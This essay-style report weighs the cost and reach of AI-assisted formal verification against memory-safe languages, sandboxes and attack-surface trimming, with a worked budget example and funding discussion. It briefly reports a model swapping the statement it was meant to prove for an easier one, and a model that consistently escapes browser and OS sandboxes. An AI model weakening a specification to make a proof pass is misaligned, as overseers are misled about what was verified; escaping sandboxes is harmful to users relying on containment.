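*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes using AI to repair an old proof. Ochem had proved some code for copying memory safely correct seven years earlier, but the proof no longer passed with the latest prover. Repairing it by hand would have taken several days of finding the failed checks, giving the solver more time and adding intermediate steps. An AI agent repaired it in about an hour with a few hints, then simplified it so that the solver could work with a limit of 120 seconds instead of 600.

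Ochem's result is a single example from the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. The conditions were also favourable, because the code was already known to be correct and contained notes for the prover on why. When code has changed, the agent must also consider that it may be wrong. Still, other AI agents moved the whole CompCert proof from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, so Ochem's result is probably not a fluke.

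An agent might also make a failing proof pass by weakening the claim. A model that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, was using once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. A person should therefore approve every change to the specification.

### How much code can anyone afford to prove?

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates how the cost grows with the size of a program. In the limited data available, proof effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, which grows with the square of the length of the specification. The specification grows roughly in line with the code. Doubling the code therefore quadruples the effort. Taking seL4 as the starting point, with 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, a program of *n* lines would need

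20 × (*n* / 10,000)² person-years,

divided by however many times faster AI makes the work.

| Lines of code | Without AI | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 person-years | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 million (about the size of Linux) | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

On these figures, nobody will prove all of Linux correct. The essay suggests starting with widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines, such as zlib (55,000), curl's library (149,000) and the SQLite database (156,000).

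The estimate is probably too pessimistic for many programs. It comes largely from seL4, whose parts depend heavily on one another, and it assumes a proof of full correctness. Anthropic proved a much narrower property for parts of 123 libraries in a few weeks. The essay's forecast that AI would speed up the work by three to ten times over the next few years was also based on results from 2024 and 2025. The Signal proof suggests this forecast was too low for writing proofs, though perhaps not for deciding what to prove.

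If effort does grow with the square of size, dividing a program into separate components reduces the total work. Ten components of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years without AI, compared with 2,000 for a single program of the same total length. This works only if the components affect one another in a few well-defined ways.

### A small core, or nearly everything

Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, wants a similar division and expects a secure core surrounded by insecure "edge" programs. Developers would keep the core small and prove it correct, and it would include at least part of the operating system's kernel. Edge programs would run with only the permissions they need. They might have more bugs than today's software, because AI will write many of them hastily, but Buterin thinks that is often better than not having the software at all.

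Buterin thinks proof works best when a program's goal is much simpler than its workings. One example is a STARK, a cryptographic method of showing that a computation was done correctly. The software is very complex, but its main security property fits in a sentence: if the check passes, the program produced the claimed output from the given input, unless someone has broken the underlying hash function. For a web page, by contrast, describing exactly what every button should do might take as long as writing the code.

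Kleppmann expects formal verification to become much more common. He argues that most developers avoid it because proving their software correct would cost more than they expect to lose from bugs. As AI makes proofs cheaper, he expects verification to become worthwhile for more programs, and the main obstacle will be persuading developers that the methods have become practical.

They disagree mainly about how far verification will spread, which depends on how much work specifications take. If AI makes only the proofs easy, verification will stay limited to programs whose rules are short and stable, much as Buterin predicts. If AI can also help people write reliable specifications, which Kleppmann thinks is manageable, verification could spread much further. For now the evidence favours Buterin's view, since DeepMind spent most of its effort on specifications and models still accept a fair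 number of wrong ones.

Galois, which sells verification, argues that defenders can't win by patching because an attacker needs only one good bug. It is alarmed that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Buterin quotes Mozilla's own engineers, who concluded instead that the number of defects is limited and that defenders can finally find them all. The 423 fixes don't show which view is right, because nobody knows how many bugs the next model will find.

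Galois overstates the case when it calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need". lean-zip needed patches outside its proved code, and any verified program needs its proof checked again when it changes. Galois's practical proposal is more modest. It would start with critical components such as access control and the barriers between programs' memory, which are similar to Buterin's core.

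The auditors at zkSecurity also oppose demanding a proof of an entire codebase. They say in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that an audit from three years ago is now almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed, because methods of finding bugs have improved. Proof has an advantage here because a better AI model can't find a counterexample to a correctly proved property if the code and the machine it runs on stay the same. The model may still find an attack that the property doesn't cover.

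Old software presents more basic problems. Banks and governments still use a lot of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and suppliers have each added their own extensions to it. Proving what a COBOL program does requires a precise mathematical account of what its instructions mean. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 1990s attempt that covered only 40% of the language. The original programmers may also have left without recording what the program was for. An AI could describe what the code does now, but someone at the bank would still have to say whether that was intended.

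A verified program may go unused. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but few developers adopted it. Applications written for OpenSSL, an unverified alternative, would have needed rewriting to use it. Anthropic avoided this problem by proving properties of libraries that people already use.

### Memory-safe languages

Developers can protect code they can't afford to prove. One way is to write it in a memory-safe language such as Rust. This is in one respect a cheap form of formal verification, because researchers have proved that Rust's rules guarantee memory safety, and the compiler automatically checks each program against those rules. But nobody has verified the whole compiler, and it has had flaws.

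The benefit depends on the program. By one common estimate, memory errors account for about 70% of vulnerabilities, but only 17% of curl's in 2026, according to Stenberg's figures. Memory safety also doesn't always prevent a crash. If the picture viewer were written in Rust, the doctored picture would normally make it crash rather than overwrite memory. That is a nuisance in a picture viewer, but an attacker could use the same kind of flaw to keep shutting down a server.

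For new code, the main work is learning the language. Existing code has to be rewritten. AI can help with that, but programs that use the old version may depend on its quirks, so people still have to check that the new version behaves as users expect. They also have to review any sections where the programmer has switched off the language's safety checks, as Rust allows.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what a program can do, so that a successful attack does less damage. If a picture viewer can read only the picture it is opening and has no network access, an attacker who takes it over can't read the user's email or send anything out. Sandboxing limits the damage from logic errors as well as memory errors, but it doesn't fix them.

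OpenSSH uses a related kind of separation. In *release 10.0*, its developers moved the code that checks users' identities into a separate program with its own memory. An attacker who exploits that code before logging in should therefore find it harder to reach the rest of the server.

Sandboxes can cause compatibility problems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.4 arrives with security fixes and a post-quantum signature option* (2026), OpenSSH now refuses to run on Linux if it can't turn on certain sandbox features, so anyone whose system lacks them has to build OpenSSH without the sandbox. Someone also has to give each part of a program enough permissions for its features to work, but not so many that the sandbox protects very little.

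Attackers can also break out of sandboxes. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes Mythos Preview as the first model to consistently get through those in modern browsers and operating systems. Anthropic was promoting its security products, but its warning fits the model's test results. Proving a barrier correct is especially useful because one verified barrier can contain a lot of unverified code, as seL4 did in DARPA's trials.

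### Removing code that attackers can reach

Developers can also make flaws harder to reach, even ones they haven't found. The simplest way is to delete unused features. For example, OpenSSH's *release 10.1* removed an experimental type of key that hardly anyone needed. Another way is to have the program check a user's identity or its own settings before running complicated code.

Anthropic tested how well Claude could find such opportunities in 25 open-source projects, with more than five million lines of code and 17,000 settings in total, according to TechRadar. It reported 493 issues. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) says that 11 of the projects were supposed to restrict some functions to logged-in users, but all 11 unintentionally let outsiders reach some code without logging in. Anthropic said these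 findings were not immediately exploitable on their own.

The study also found 162 risky combinations of settings that the programs accepted without explanation. Of these, 94 silently turned off a security control. In four projects, an administrator could block a computer by name, but the block worked only if the server looked up the names of connecting computers. With lookups turned off, the server compared the blocked name with a numerical address, found no match, and let the computer in.

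One flaw in OpenSSH took more than one attempt to fix. The server read and processed a new type of cryptographic key before checking whether the administrator allowed it. This exposed about 4,500 lines of experimental code to anyone on the network, even on servers that had disabled the feature. In August the developers moved the check earlier, but Claude found two ways around it. A client could give a false key type, or send a certificate that led to the same code by another route. Anthropic and the maintainers then added checks inside the code that reads the keys.

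The final version, released in October, cut the amount of OpenSSH code that outsiders could reach before logging in by about a fifth. This made any unknown flaws in the code they could no longer reach harder to exploit, without anyone having to find them first. But the same release enabled a post-quantum signature algorithm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026). Servers that accept these signatures need to run that code before login again, so some of the benefit may not last.

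This approach still takes maintainers' time. The 493 issues come to about 20 per project, and someone has to decide whether each exposed feature has a purpose. Claude tests a proposed restriction by checking that the program behaves exactly as before under its default settings. If the restriction would change what happens under other settings, Claude leaves the decision to a person, who may know of users who rely on those settings.

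Trimming a program also doesn't protect it from flaws in other software. In November, OpenSSH needed an urgent update because attackers could get past its password check on some Linux systems. According to Linuxiac's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 Released to Fix Critical Password Authentication Bypass*, the cause was outside OpenSSH. A proof about OpenSSH alone might also have missed the flaw if it assumed the outside code worked.

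### Dividing up 1,000 hours

Suppose a company runs a website where people store scanned documents. A cryptographic library encrypts the documents, a parser opens the uploaded files, and the web interface changes every week. The company's engineers have 1,000 hours a year for security. AI agents write the proofs, the company pays for computing separately, and each rule takes a person ten hours to specify and review. (All these figures are invented.)

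The cryptographic library needs 20 rules, mostly from published standards, and two of them change during the year, so the work takes 220 hours. The company wants to prove only that no file can crash the parser. The engineers can adapt an existing fuzz test for this, as Anthropic did, so they need 40 hours for setup and 30 to review updates.

The web interface has 300 rules, and ten are added or changed each week, or 500 in a 50-week year. Specifying and reviewing all 800 would take 8,000 hours, eight times the budget. Even if AI halved the time per rule, the work would take 4,000 hours.

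But a few of those rules matter much more than the rest, especially the ones that stop users from opening each other's documents. The engineers could move the permission checks into a small separate component with 15 rules, 12 of which change during the year. That would take 270 hours. A reasonable plan would then be:

| Part of the product | Protection | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Proof that it follows the standards and doesn't leak keys through timing | 220 |
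| File parser | Proof that no file can crash it | 70 |
| File parser | Sandbox with no network access | 50 |
| Permission checks | Proof that users can open only documents they own or that others have shared with them | 270 |
| Rest of the web interface | Removing unused features and checking combinations of settings | 100 |
| Rest of the web interface | Tests, audits and triage | 290 |

The engineers should build the sandbox first, because it takes little time and protects users while the parser's proof is unfinished. They should also write the web interface in a memory-safe language, as most web developers already do.

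The plan's weakness is that it may protect the part that is easiest to prove instead of the part attackers are most likely to use. That part may be the web interface, since about a third of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck recorded in early 2026 were in systems that run websites. If the company found an existing verified library with the cryptography it needed, it could spend most of those 220 hours on the web interface.

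### Who pays when the maintainers are volunteers

A company can weigh these costs against its own losses, but a volunteer project has less reason to. Kleppmann points out that users, not developers, bear most of the cost of bugs. Suppose a proof costs $100,000 and would prevent $500,000 of expected damage, of which only $20,000 would fall on the project. The proof would save society an expected $400,000 overall, but the project would lose $80,000 by paying for it. Each company that uses the software may also wait for another to pay, since it would benefit either way.

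Cheaper proofs help, but somebody has to pay for upkeep. Suppose a full-time engineer costs $150,000 a year, and keeping a library's proof and specification up to date takes a tenth of that engineer's time. Upkeep would then cost $15,000 a year per library, or about $1.8 million a year for all 123 libraries in Anthropic's project. This is a small sum for the companies that rely on these libraries, but maintainers who already can't keep up with vulnerability reports don't have time to do the work unpaid.

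AI companies now pay for much of the work. Anthropic and Google paid for their own big verification projects, and both contributed to the Linux Foundation's grants for maintainers. The OpenAI Foundation's planned spending on making society more resilient to AI could reach billions of dollars, though it isn't specifically for proofs. These companies have good reasons to help, since their models have added to maintainers' work, but they can stop paying when their priorities change.

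The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* warns that efforts to find and disclose flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects are healthy enough to respond. The same applies to proofs, so a funder could check whether a project has maintainers from more than one organisation before paying for a proof that only one person would know how to update.

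Governments have mostly paid for research. DARPA funded the verified quadcopter and helicopter, and has since started PROVERS, a programme to develop proof tools that ordinary engineers can use. Its TRACTOR programme funds work on translating C code into Rust automatically. Neither programme is meant to pay volunteers to maintain proofs over the long term. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency comes closer because it spends public money on maintaining open-source software, which could in principle include proofs.
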